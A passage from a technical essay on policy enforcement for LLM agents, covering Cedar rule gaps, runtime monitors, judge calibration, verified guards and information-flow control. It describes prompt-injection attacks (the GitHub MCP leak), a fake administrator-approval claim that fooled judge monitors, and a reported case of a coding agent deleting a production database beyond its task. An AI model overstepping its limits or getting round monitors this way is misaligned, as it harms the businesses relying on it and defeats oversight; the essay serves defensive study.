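The second line follows from the first if the call never states a date later than the true one (*d* ≤ *D*), but the rule doesn't ensure this. The coffee machine call broke the condition by giving the delivery date, which was four weeks after the purchase. By itself, the rule proves only that no refund call *states* a date more than 90 days old, so the shop could still refund an older order.

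Cedar's analysis can't find this gap because *D* does not appear in the policy. The analysis covers every possible value of `orderDate` and treats each one only as a date.

The refund policy in Uchibeke's paper has a similar weakness. It denies any refund that lacks a reason code from an approved list. If the model picks the code, the check establishes only that the model picked an approved code, not that the customer had an approved reason.

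| Value in the rule | Where it comes from | What the check proves |
|---|---|---|
| Customer tier | token signed by the login service | the login service recorded this tier when it issued the token |
| Refund amount | model | the tool receives no amount above the limit |
| Order date | model | the call states no date older than 90 days |
| Reason code | model | the call names an approved reason |

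The amount is the only model-supplied value in the table that the tool turns directly into an effect. The date and the reason are model-supplied descriptions of something in the past, and the check constrains only those descriptions.

### Closing the date gap

The most direct repair is a check inside the tool. `issue_refund` would take an order number, read the purchase date from the order database and refuse if it was more than 90 days ago. This also covers callers that don't go through the gateway, such as a script that staff run by hand. AWS argues against relying on checks like these because security rules scattered across many tools are hard to audit. That objection is fair for rules about who may call which tool, but it is weaker here because the order database holds the purchase date and the tool already has to read the order to pay the refund.

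Another option is to replace the model's date with the one in the order record, as mentioned earlier. If the application does this before the gateway evaluates the call, the Cedar rule can stay as it is, and *d* = *D* as long as the lookup works and the database is right.

A third repair keeps the model's date but compares it with the record. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that InfoQ (2026) describes, lets a policy refer to earlier calls in the same session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has an example in which an agent may transfer money only to an account number that a lookup returned within the past hour. For the refund agent, the corresponding condition might read:

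```
formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Shop___get_order"::response{
  eventResource: resource,
  output.order_id: context.input.order_id,
  output.purchase_date: context.input.order_date
}
```

The refund would run only if `get_order` had recently returned the same order number together with the same purchase date, so the gateway would have blocked the coffee machine refund. The rule needs to compare both because, if it compared only the dates, the agent could look up a recent order and use its date to refund an old one.

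The shop also has to put this condition in the same policy as the $500 limit. One applicable permit is enough to allow a call, so if the shop adds the condition in a new `permit` policy and leaves its old permit for refunds under $500 in place, the old permit still lets the coffee machine refund through.

AWS's *Temporal policies* notes that the caller chooses the session ID. Starting a new session doesn't get around this rule, because the new session's history contains no lookup and the gateway denies the refund. It does get around limits that count earlier calls, because the count resets.

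### The confused deputy

So far the agent has made honest mistakes with its permissions. A different problem arises when someone else gets the agent to use them.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let the compiler write there. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

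The permission check worked correctly. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler, which had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to indicate which one it was using. His solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name, and a user without access to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

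A shop's agent can end up in the compiler's position. Suppose `get_order` accepts any order number, and the gateway permits the call because the caller is the shop's service agent. A customer asks about order 7731, which belongs to a stranger, and the agent reads out the stranger's address. The customer had no permission to see that order, but the gateway checked only the agent's permission.

The example policy in Brooker's post identifies the caller only by the username `refund-agent`, so it doesn't distinguish between customers. Brooker also describes a better arrangement, where the agent works for a human user and inherits a subset of that user's permissions. If the token identifies the customer, the tool can check whether that customer owns the order and reject requests for anyone else's, however they are worded.

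Language models make the problem worse. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", because a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A customer's email and the developer's instructions both reach it as text. According to The Record, the usual fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That seems right for the model itself, which, unlike a rewritten compiler, can't reliably track whose authority it is using. But the program around the model has a record of who logged in and can attach that person's authority to each call without relying on the model.

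Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC post's suggestion that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

### A permitted deletion

The same reasoning supports *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. An incident in April 2026 shows what can happen without it.

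PocketOS, a company whose customers include car-rental businesses, kept its production database on Railway, a cloud hosting service. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a Cursor coding agent deleted that database and its backups on 24 April while working on a task in staging, the environment for testing changes. The agent was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

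Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token stored on the user's machine and sent Railway a `volumeDelete` request for a production volume, a unit of disk storage. The request was well formed and the token was genuine. Railway's API treated it like any request from a deployment script and deleted the volume at once. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway later recovered the data and found that the backups had only looked unavailable, because the deletion had also removed them from the records the dashboard displays.

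The token permitted deletion anywhere in the account, while the task called for work in staging, and the API could check only the token's scope. Railway offered narrower tokens, including some limited to a single environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. The coding agent had permission to delete the production database because nobody had removed that permission, and it's doubtful that anyone at PocketOS ever decided the agent should have it.

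Railway would have refused the same request if the token had been limited to staging, whatever reasoning led the agent to send it, so this incident does not show that permissions failed. A policy gateway in front of the agent's official tools might not have stopped the request, because the agent sent it directly with a token from the disk. Anderson's first requirement rules out this kind of bypass.

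A narrower token has limits too. If the agent's job had been to delete unused production volumes, it would have needed permission to delete production volumes. The call that deletes an abandoned volume has the same form as the call that deletes the live database's volume. A rule could distinguish the two calls only if a trusted record showed which volumes were in use.

Railway's repair avoids this difficulty by delaying every deletion, so no program has to work out which ones were mistakes. Its API now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion, as its dashboard already did. Somebody still has to notice a mistake within that time, which seems likely for a company's main database and less likely for an archive that people open once a year.

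### What permissions can bound

The best argument for permissions is that they hold whatever the model has read or concluded. They run in another program, so a persuasive email that changes what an agent proposes can't change them. Brooker accepts that prompting and alignment help agents succeed but argues that neither is sufficient for safety, because the flexibility developers want from agents makes their behaviour hard to predict. A limit outside the agent lets a developer reason about the worst case without predicting what the model will do.

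Uchibeke, whose company develops the Open Agent Passport, tested this by offering a $5,000 bounty to people who could talk an agent into forbidden actions. Under a permissive policy, attackers fooled the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the attackers in the two conditions were only "comparable". If a policy forbids the action attackers want, no attempt should succeed unless the monitor has a bug. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 879 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The 74.6% figure is perhaps more useful, because it shows how little protection the model gave on its own. Uchibeke's list of things the system does not defend against includes authorised actions with unintended side effects, which is a fair description of what happened to PocketOS.

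Permissions also limit the damage when the agent goes wrong in ways that no rule anticipated. Brooker's example is a policy that allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price. If the agent is also limited to the logged-in customer's orders from the past 90 days, and those orders total $620, the shop can lose at most $620 in refunds to that customer, even if everything the customer says is false. The customer with the coffee grinder could still get $180 by lying, but the shop can calculate its largest possible loss from its own records without knowing who is lying.

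Such a bound is useful when a field in the call measures the harm, as the refund amount does. A volume's ID doesn't indicate how much harm deleting the volume would do. One deletion may be harmless while another stops a business, so a limit of one deletion per session restricts the agent but does little to bound the loss.

Brooker's refund policy also needs more than a check on each call. The Cedar code in the same post tests only the caller's username and whether the amount is under $500. It doesn't check the purchase price or earlier refunds. Suppose a customer returns a $490 camera and the agent calls `issue_refund` for $490. The gateway allows the call. If the payment service's reply is lost and the agent repeats the call, the gateway allows it again. Unless the tool itself refuses a second refund, the shop refunds $980 for a $490 camera.

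A better-written rule of the same type wouldn't help. A rule that depends only on the call *c* is a function *f*(*c*), and the two calls are identical, so it must allow both or block both. After *n* such calls, the rule guarantees only that the total is less than 500*n* dollars. InfoQ observes that auditing and automated analysis both rely on Cedar always giving the same answer to the same request. Allowing the first refund and blocking the second requires a monitor or tool that keeps a record of the first.

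## Rules over sequences of actions

A monitor with memory can block the second refund on the $490 camera. It keeps a *state*, a summary of the calls so far, and updates it after every call it allows. The third premise of the safety argument, that a call comes in a permitted sequence, depends on such monitors.

### Giving the monitor a memory

Suppose the shop requires a customer to log in before the agent refunds any of that customer's orders. The monitor can enforce this with an *automaton*, a simple machine that moves between states as events arrive. Write *p* and *q* for any two customers:

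| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| nobody logged in | *p* logs in | *p* logged in |
| nobody logged in | refund on any order | violation |
| *p* logged in | *q* logs in | *q* logged in |
| *p* logged in | refund on *p*'s order | *p* logged in |
| *p* logged in | refund on anyone else's order | violation |

The monitor blocks any call that would lead to "violation" and stays in its current state. It needs one register to hold the customer's identity, because the shop can't list all its future customers as separate states. Like the purchase date, the login and the order's owner must come from trusted records, not from the model.

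"At most $500 in refunds per customer per day" needs a counter for each customer *k* and day *w*. Let *s*<sub>*k*,*w*</sub> be the total refunded so far, starting at zero. When the agent proposes a refund of *v* dollars, the monitor

- blocks it if *s*<sub>*k*,*w*</sub> + *v* > 500;
- otherwise allows it and adds *v* to *s*<sub>*k*,*w*</sub>.

The first camera refund brings the counter to 490. The second would bring it to 980, so the monitor blocks it.

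This works only if the counter goes up at the right moment. In the camera example, the payment service's reply was lost, so a monitor that waited for the reply would still have a count of zero when the agent tried again. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids this by recording a reservation before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, the monitor keeps the reservation, along with any quota the call used up.

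For the customer who falsely reported forty broken orders in a week, the daily cap lowers the possible loss from $20,000 to $3,500 over seven calendar days. The system must take the date from a trusted clock, and it counts each account separately, so a person with two accounts can receive twice the cap.

### What a gate can enforce

Schneider showed that a mechanism that works by stopping a program can enforce only safety properties. Ray extends this result to a gate that acts before each irreversible tool call. When the gate finds a violation, it blocks that one action and lets the agent continue, whereas Schneider's mechanism ends the run.

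Ray requires a gate to be *sound* and *transparent*. Soundness means that the actions that run never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. Transparency means that if everything the agent proposes complies, the gate lets all of it through unchanged. This second requirement rules out a gate that blocks everything, which would be sound but useless.

The theorem starts from a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, called predicates, that the gate can look up. Relative to those predicates, a deterministic gate can soundly and transparently enforce a policy that permits at least one sequence of actions if and only if

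1. the policy is a safety property, and
2. an automaton of the gate's type can recognise the policy's *good histories*, the finite sequences of actions that contain no violation.

One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. If such an automaton exists, the gate runs it alongside the agent and refuses any action that would move the automaton into a violating state.

For the other half, suppose a policy is not a safety property. Then some endless sequence of actions breaks it even though every finite prefix of that sequence could still continue in a compliant way. At each step the gate has to allow the next action, because the agent may be on one of the compliant paths and a transparent gate can't interfere with those. The gate therefore allows the whole sequence, so it isn't sound. The same argument applies if the gate can substitute a different action.

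Ray's email and payments assistant has three rules, and they need very different things from the gate:

| Rule | Memory needed | What the gate must look up |
|---|---|---|
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | one bit | whether the user has revoked access |
| Keep each recipient's transfers under a daily cap | one counter per recipient per day | recipient, amount and date |
| Send no personal data to unapproved recipients | none | the approved list, and whether the email contains personal data |

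The personal-data rule is the hardest of the three, although it needs no memory. The theorem would cover it if the gate had a predicate that always determined correctly whether an email contains personal data, but nobody has such a predicate. The theorem therefore separates remembering, which software can do exactly, from judging what an email means.

### Rules that say "eventually"

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails the first condition because a confirmation could always still come. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to allow it, since a later confirmation would make the sequence comply. The money is then gone even if no confirmation ever comes.

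Older work on monitors offered a way around this. Ray recounts that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied *edit automata*, monitors that can hold back an action and release it later. Such a monitor would buffer the payment until the confirmation arrived. This assumes the payment can wait, and it means the confirmation comes before the money moves. A shop that accepts that order could simply write the rule as "no payment before confirmation", which is a safety property.

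Adding a deadline doesn't let a gate enforce the rule either. "An email follows every refund within an hour" is a safety property, because any violation is detectable by the end of the hour. But the violation occurs when the hour passes without an email, and a gate can block only the agent's calls.

Several systems deal with unfinished duties by treating the end of the session as an action. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks *open duties*, such as a booking the user has asked for, and blocks the agent's `done` call while any remain. For the refund agent, the rule would be "no `done` while a refund lacks its email". This is a safety property that a gate can enforce, but it doesn't guarantee that the email is sent. The agent may crash or run out of steps, or the mail server may be down, and in each case the session never reaches an approved end.

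Because the agent doesn't control the results of its tool calls, MENTOR models the agent and its environment as two players in a game, in which the environment chooses each result. It marks a call as unsafe if the call would make a violation unavoidable. It also advises the agent which call would make progress, since an agent whose calls are only rejected may keep proposing blocked ones.

### Checking a policy before it goes live

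Before relying on a policy, a developer would want to know at least that it can block something. A cap with a misplaced condition might never apply, and the logs would show nothing wrong. AWS can check for problems like this in Cedar policies because Cedar's rules don't depend on earlier requests.

Ray proves that no general method can decide whether a policy rules out any behaviour if the policy language has memory in the form of two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so one can write a policy whose violation corresponds to the program halting. A method that could decide this for every policy would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

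Enforcement is possible despite this result, because a monitor only has to follow the automaton one step at a time, without predicting where the automaton will end up.

Ordinary caps also avoid the problem. Ray describes a restricted language in which counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and a rule for one customer never refers to another customer's counter. Two simplifications make the analysis finite. Under a $500 cap, all totals above $500 behave alike, so the analysis needs only the amounts from 0 to 50,000 cents and one extra value for "over the cap". And if the agent can break the rule for any customer, it can do so in a sequence that involves only that customer, so the analysis needs to cover only one customer. The analysis may still take a long time, but its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the policy.

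This language covers rules that require logging in before access, set daily caps or allow nothing after revocation. It doesn't cover "a customer's total refunds may never exceed the customer's total purchases", because that rule compares two running totals. A developer might well be able to analyse that rule by hand, but Ray's method would not apply to it.

### When a predicate needs a judge

To decide whether "contains personal data" holds, the gate has to rely on a judge, usually a language model that gives each proposed action a risk score. The gate blocks the action if the score is at or above a threshold θ. It can let a violation through (a *miss*) or stop a compliant action (a *false block*). Lowering θ reduces misses and increases false blocks.

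For a given judge and set of cases, a curve can show the lowest possible rate of false blocks at each rate of misses. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that no rule or combination of rules can do better than the best such curve without more information. In one experiment, Ray built pairs of cases with identical calls, where the instruction came from the user in one case and from an untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that reads only the call can't do better than chance on these pairs. With the context supplied and ties counted as half, a judge with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised case as riskier 96.7% of the time, while a judge with 3 billion did so 56.1% of the time.

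A developer also has to choose θ. *Conformal calibration* is a method for choosing it with a guarantee. The developer collects *n* known violations, has the judge score them and sorts the scores. To keep the chance of an unsafe session at or below δ when a session has up to *H* actions, the developer sets θ to the score in position

⌊(*n* + 1)δ / *H*⌋

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding down.

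Suppose a shop has 99 known violations, sessions with a single action, and δ = 5%. The formula gives position 5. If the next violation is *exchangeable* with the 99, meaning that their order carries no information, then, ignoring ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The violation goes undetected only if its score falls below θ, which requires one of the lowest five places, so the chance is 5%.

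The 5% is an average over sessions and over the possible sets of 99 examples, so a shop with an unlucky set may have a higher rate. The figure does not apply to any particular email. The guarantee also depends on future violations resembling the collected ones, which is doubtful when the shop changes its products or attackers change their methods.

The guarantee can also be empty. If the formula gives position 0, the gate keeps the miss rate below 5% by blocking every action. With δ = 5%, this happens when the developer has fewer than 19 violations for single-action sessions, or fewer than 399 for sessions of 20 actions. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids the division by *H*, but requires the sessions to be exchangeable.

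Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that agents read. Only 35 of the instructions were violations, and each calibration run used half of them, so at δ = 5% every judge blocked everything. At δ = 10%, a judge built on Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations and blocked 78.0% of legitimate instructions. The instructions were short and lacked the surrounding conversation, so a judge might do better in a real deployment. Still, a certificate should always come with its rate of false blocks, because a judge can miss few violations while blocking most legitimate instructions.

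Attackers can break exchangeability on purpose. Ray added to the judge's input a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action. With θ fixed at 0.5, the miss rate clearly rose for 8 of 11 judges, by between 20 and 60 percentage points. For Gemma-2-9B it rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 missed slightly fewer violations with the added claim, though the change was too small to be sure of. The claim could not have affected the transfer cap or the revocation rule, which do not use the judge.

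If the developer could prove that no attack raises the chance of a miss by more than η per action, the bound would become δ + *H*η. Testing a few attacks can't establish that upper limit on η, only a lower one.

### After a block

The theory so far treats a blocked action as if nothing had happened, but the agent usually receives an error message and does something else. Ray gives the example of two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a first block, one system stops and the other proposes a new violation. A developer can't tell from logs recorded without a gate which system is running, and so can't use them to predict how well a gate will work or what its drawbacks will be.

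The effect showed up when Ray ran an agent with a live gate. Over 949 episodes per condition, a strict judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded with or without the gate, yet the gate blocked 85% of calls. In a rerun of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. In those 5, blocking one call had led the agent to act differently, and another attack then worked. With a more lenient judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, which is no clear improvement.

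Agents also retry blocked actions. In tests of LEANGUARD, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions. When the monitor returned the violated rule and a hint, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across five models, the number of denied actions that agents later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 34 to 48.

### Proofs about working monitors

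Three recent systems enforce rules over sequences of actions and come with proofs: LEANGUARD, Agent-C (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*) and Soteria (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026, *SOTERIA*). They differ most in when they check the rules.

Agent-C checks a call while the model is still producing it. Its rules use words such as `Before` and `After`. One rule requires a lookup by email to have returned an order's owner before the agent opens that order. Agent-C translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into logic, and a solver determines whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call. It can then regenerate from the start of the function name with open models, but has to request a new answer from models behind a company's API.

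Kamath and colleagues prove that every tool call Agent-C releases keeps the trace compliant, and that every run with an approved ending satisfies the whole specification. The ending matters for rules with `After`, such as a rule that the agent must close a file after opening it. A trace with a file still open counts as compliant, since the agent may still close it. If the agent stops there, Agent-C records an error ending, which the second theorem doesn't cover.

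LEANGUARD checks a fully formed call just before it runs. Its rules can refer only to the past. They can test whether something held at the previous relevant event, whether it ever happened, or whether a condition has held ever since some event. A call can run only if it has a permit, meets every requirement and triggers no prohibition. If a fact is missing or malformed, LEANGUARD denies the call.

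Its developers wrote the rules and the checker in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. Sankar and colleagues prove that for every possible history, the checker's answer matches a separate definition of what the rules mean. Lean verifies this proof, which covers the same code that makes the decisions, so anyone writing a safety case can worry much less about a bug in the decision procedure than about a wrong rule or a wrong fact.

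Soteria checks the agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. The model writes a plan with branches, and a program called Dafny tries to prove that every path through it follows the rules and can't get stuck. In one example, the plan for cancelling a flight looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was within 24 hours. The rules also require a check that the customer hasn't already flown. The plan omits that check, so Soteria rejects it and sends it back for repair, whereas a gate would have found the problem only when the agent tried to cancel.

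Planning ahead also helps enforce rules that require a follow-up action. One such rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria verifies that every successful path through the plan includes the follow-up action, and it checks for any still outstanding when the task ends.

The agent may still depart from its plan, and some plans never pass verification within the eight allowed retries. Soteria therefore adds a monitor that checks each call against the trace. In an experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 80% of tasks were free of violations with verified plans and no monitor. Adding the monitor raised this to 100%.

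### What the benchmarks measure

All three groups used versions of τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. Kamath et al. used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. He et al. used 164 tasks from a later version, τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, whose tasks are longer and involve files and documents. In the table, a task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

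| System and model | Tasks | No violations, without → with | Success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | retail | 87.7% → 100% | 46.5% → 90.4% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | airline | 82.0% → 100% | 52.0% → 88.0% |
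| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 55.8% → 100% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The 100% figures come close to restating the theorems. Sankar et al. say that LEANGUARD's own result of zero violations "holds by construction" because the same rules are used to admit calls and count violations. Such a result confirms that the software works as designed, but it can't reveal a missing rule. He et al. also corrected and added rules while auditing their results, so their score refers to the final set.

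The success figures are more informative, since no theorem guarantees them. Some of the gain is automatic, because a task completed with a violation doesn't count as a success, and removing the violation makes it count. On the airline tasks, Soteria also raised the share that Opus 4.6 completed, with or without violations, from 64.0% to 88.0%. On Toolathlon that share fell from 30.2% to 18.6%, though the agent no longer broke rules to complete tasks. Soteria's planning also raised the average cost of an airline task to $0.80, from $0.32 without any guard.

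Agent-C showed its clearest benefit in adversarial tests. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful goal in 29.4% of runs without a guard and in none with Agent-C. The exact percentage deserves little weight because there were so few scenarios.

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on 278 tasks each, with and without LEANGUARD. In the 1,390 episodes without the guard, at least 33 forbidden calls changed records, across 28 episodes. With the guard, none did. Task success fell from 72.7% without the guard to 68.9% when the agent received only a refusal, and to 70.9% when it also received feedback. The drop to 70.9% is small enough to be chance. A language model that judged the episodes against the full written policy found violations in 9.7% of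 episodes without the guard and 6.5% with the guard and feedback. Some of the remaining reported violations were the judge's errors, and others concerned requirements that nobody had written as formal rules.

On DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the test deployment let the agent read but not write. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require writing, success on legitimate tasks stayed at 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The telecom result is better evidence that such a guard can be both strict and usable, though only for agents that mostly look things up.

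### What the proofs take for granted

Each proof holds only if the rules are right and the monitor receives true facts. Agent-C, for instance, can query the order database to check whether a refund goes to the original payment method. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes this data. In a real shop, an employee could refund the same order between Agent-C's check and the agent's payment. Soteria relies on *contracts*, descriptions of what each tool requires and returns. If a tool's result contradicts its contract, Soteria stops the run, because the plan's verification may no longer be valid.

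A customer's consent is especially hard to establish. Many of the benchmark's rules require the customer to agree before the agent changes an order. For Agent-C, the researchers added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which records the approval in the trace. The agent calls this tool itself, so a rule that requires the call before a refund proves only that the agent reported an approval. In LEANGUARD, the program around the model creates a proposal with the exact action and details, and a confirmation is valid once, for that proposal only, so changing the amount requires a new confirmation. But in the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced consent that the customer had not given. Sankar and colleagues exclude the step from conversation to consent record from what they proved.

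Identity checks have a similar weakness. The retail policy treats a customer as identified once the agent has found the account by email address, or by name and postcode. Agent-C can guarantee that this lookup came first and returned the order's owner, but someone who knows a neighbour's email address would still pass as that neighbour.

Some harm comes from what an agent writes to the user rather than from its tool calls. In all 289 attack episodes that still succeeded against LEANGUARD with feedback, it admitted no call that changed anything, and in 158 of them it admitted no call at all. The harmful messages included a wrong bill amount, a request for passport details under a false pretext and a manipulated diagnosis.

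## Rules about where data comes from and goes

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that data comes from permitted sources and goes to permitted places. This premise concerns how information the agent gets from one call is used in the arguments of the next. A monitor can check every call and the order of the calls without tracking this.

### A leak made of permitted calls

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on agents connected to GitHub, where developers keep code in public and private repositories. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, so an attacker can post one containing instructions for an agent. When the repository's owner asks an agent to review the open issues, the agent reads the instructions, opens the owner's private repositories and publishes details from them in the public one. In the demonstration, these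 details included the owner's salary.

The owner and the agent acting for the owner both had the right to do each of these things, so a permission check on each call would have allowed them all. The tools also worked as intended, and Invariant Labs found no flaw in GitHub's server code. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the harm to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

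A rule over sequences can stop this leak. Invariant Labs suggests allowing an agent only one repository per session, but that would also stop it from copying a bug fix between two public repositories. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a narrower rule that bars an agent from posting to a public place once it has read both untrusted and private material, so work that stays within public repositories can continue.

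### Labels and the check before a call

*Information-flow control* enforces rules of this kind by attaching labels to data. A secrecy label records who may read a piece of data, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have written it. When software combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter label of each type:

- readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)
- *xy* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted.

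In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, contains unreleased sales figures, and only Alex and Priya may read it. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the monitor stops it from replying to Marco on its own, even though there has been no attack.

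The monitor checks the labels just before each call with outside effects. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes two basic rules. A consequential call may run only if trusted data alone led to it, and data may leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The first rule blocks hidden instructions, and the second limits what data those instructions can leak if they get through.

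Language models make it hard to keep the labels useful. Nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the output has to take the combined label of everything the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. After a morning of reading email, an agent may be unable to act on any of the data it holds or send it to anyone.

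### Noninterference

The strongest version of a flow rule is *noninterference*. Informally, changing the secrets must change nothing that an outsider can see. Let *F* be a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and write *x* ~ *y* if *x* and *y* look identical to the outsider. Then *F* satisfies noninterference if and only if

for all inputs *x* and *y*, if *x* ~ *y* then *F*(*x*) ~ *F*(*y*).

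The same definition covers trust if ~ relates any two values that differ only in untrusted data. It then requires that an attacker's text not change the trusted part of the output.

The definition of noninterference compares two runs, so a single trace can't show whether an agent meets it. Suppose one agent reads a customer's balance and always sends a stranger the word "Hello". Another reads the balance and sends the stranger "Hello" if it is above $1,000 and "Hi" otherwise. For a customer with $5,000, the two agents produce identical traces. The first agent satisfies noninterference and the second doesn't, so no test of that trace alone can classify both correctly. A safety property, by contrast, allows or forbids each execution separately. Computer scientists call a property of a whole set of executions, such as noninterference, a *hyperproperty*.

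A monitor can check only the current run, so it has to be stricter than the definition. It could forbid every message to a stranger after the agent has read a balance, but that would also block the harmless agent that always sends "Hello".

Tracking labels only on the steps that actually run is not strict enough. In this program, `balance` is secret and everything else starts out public:

```
over = True
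flag = True
if balance > 1000: flag = False
if flag: over = False
if over: send_email(stranger, "Hello")
```

With $5,000 in the account, `flag` becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the fourth line, so `over` keeps its public label and the email goes out. With $500, `over` becomes false and no email goes out. The stranger can tell the two cases apart, although the email never depended on anything labelled secret. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) traces this trick to the 1970s and shows that it works against CaMeL, one of the best-known flow-control systems for agents.

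### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025; revised for a security conference in 2026). CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models and an *interpreter*, a program that runs code line by line. Suppose an employee of the shop asks the agent to refund the faulty item in order 7802, which contains a $60 kettle and a $180 mixer. The employee adds that the customer's latest ticket says which item is faulty.

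1. The planning model reads only the employee's request, which counts as trusted, and writes a short program. In simplified form:

```
order  = get_order("7802")
ticket = get_latest_ticket("7802")
item   = ask_reader("Which item is faulty?", ticket, order.items)
issue_refund("7802", amount=item.price)
```

2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the order and the ticket.
3. A second model reads the ticket and returns an item. It has no tools.
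4. The interpreter records that `item`, and therefore the refund amount, depends on the ticket as well as the order.
5. Before the refund runs, a policy decides whether data from a ticket may influence it.

An instruction in the ticket to email the shop's customer list to a stranger has no effect, because the planning model never receives it, the program contains no email call, and the model that reads the ticket can't make one. But a customer with a broken kettle can still collect $180 by writing a ticket that gets that model to return "mixer". Only the policy in step 5 can prevent this, and if it forbids tickets from influencing refunds, it also blocks the employee's legitimate request.

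In CaMeL's own results on AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks hidden in data, one of 963 attacks succeeded with OpenAI's o4-mini-high and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL's task completion rate ranged from 62.5% in banking to 81.4% in office work.

Garby and colleagues later reran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on and off, and compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori. Randori can mark chosen untrusted data as trusted, which is called *endorsement*.

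| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 432 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 432 of 432 |

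The completion rates are rough, because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times. Even so, CaMeL's policies nearly halved the number of completed tasks while preventing only a handful of attacks. Writing the plan before reading any untrusted data had already stopped most attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a tool or a file that a plan written for the task alone would never use. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the policies, and a developer would learn more from the other 47 pairings.

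The trick with `flag` and `over` also matters less in CaMeL than it might seem, because a planning model that has read only an honest request is unlikely to write such a program. The second leak that Garby and colleagues found is in CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the part that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so a program that keeps retrying could reveal the whole secret, one bit at a time.

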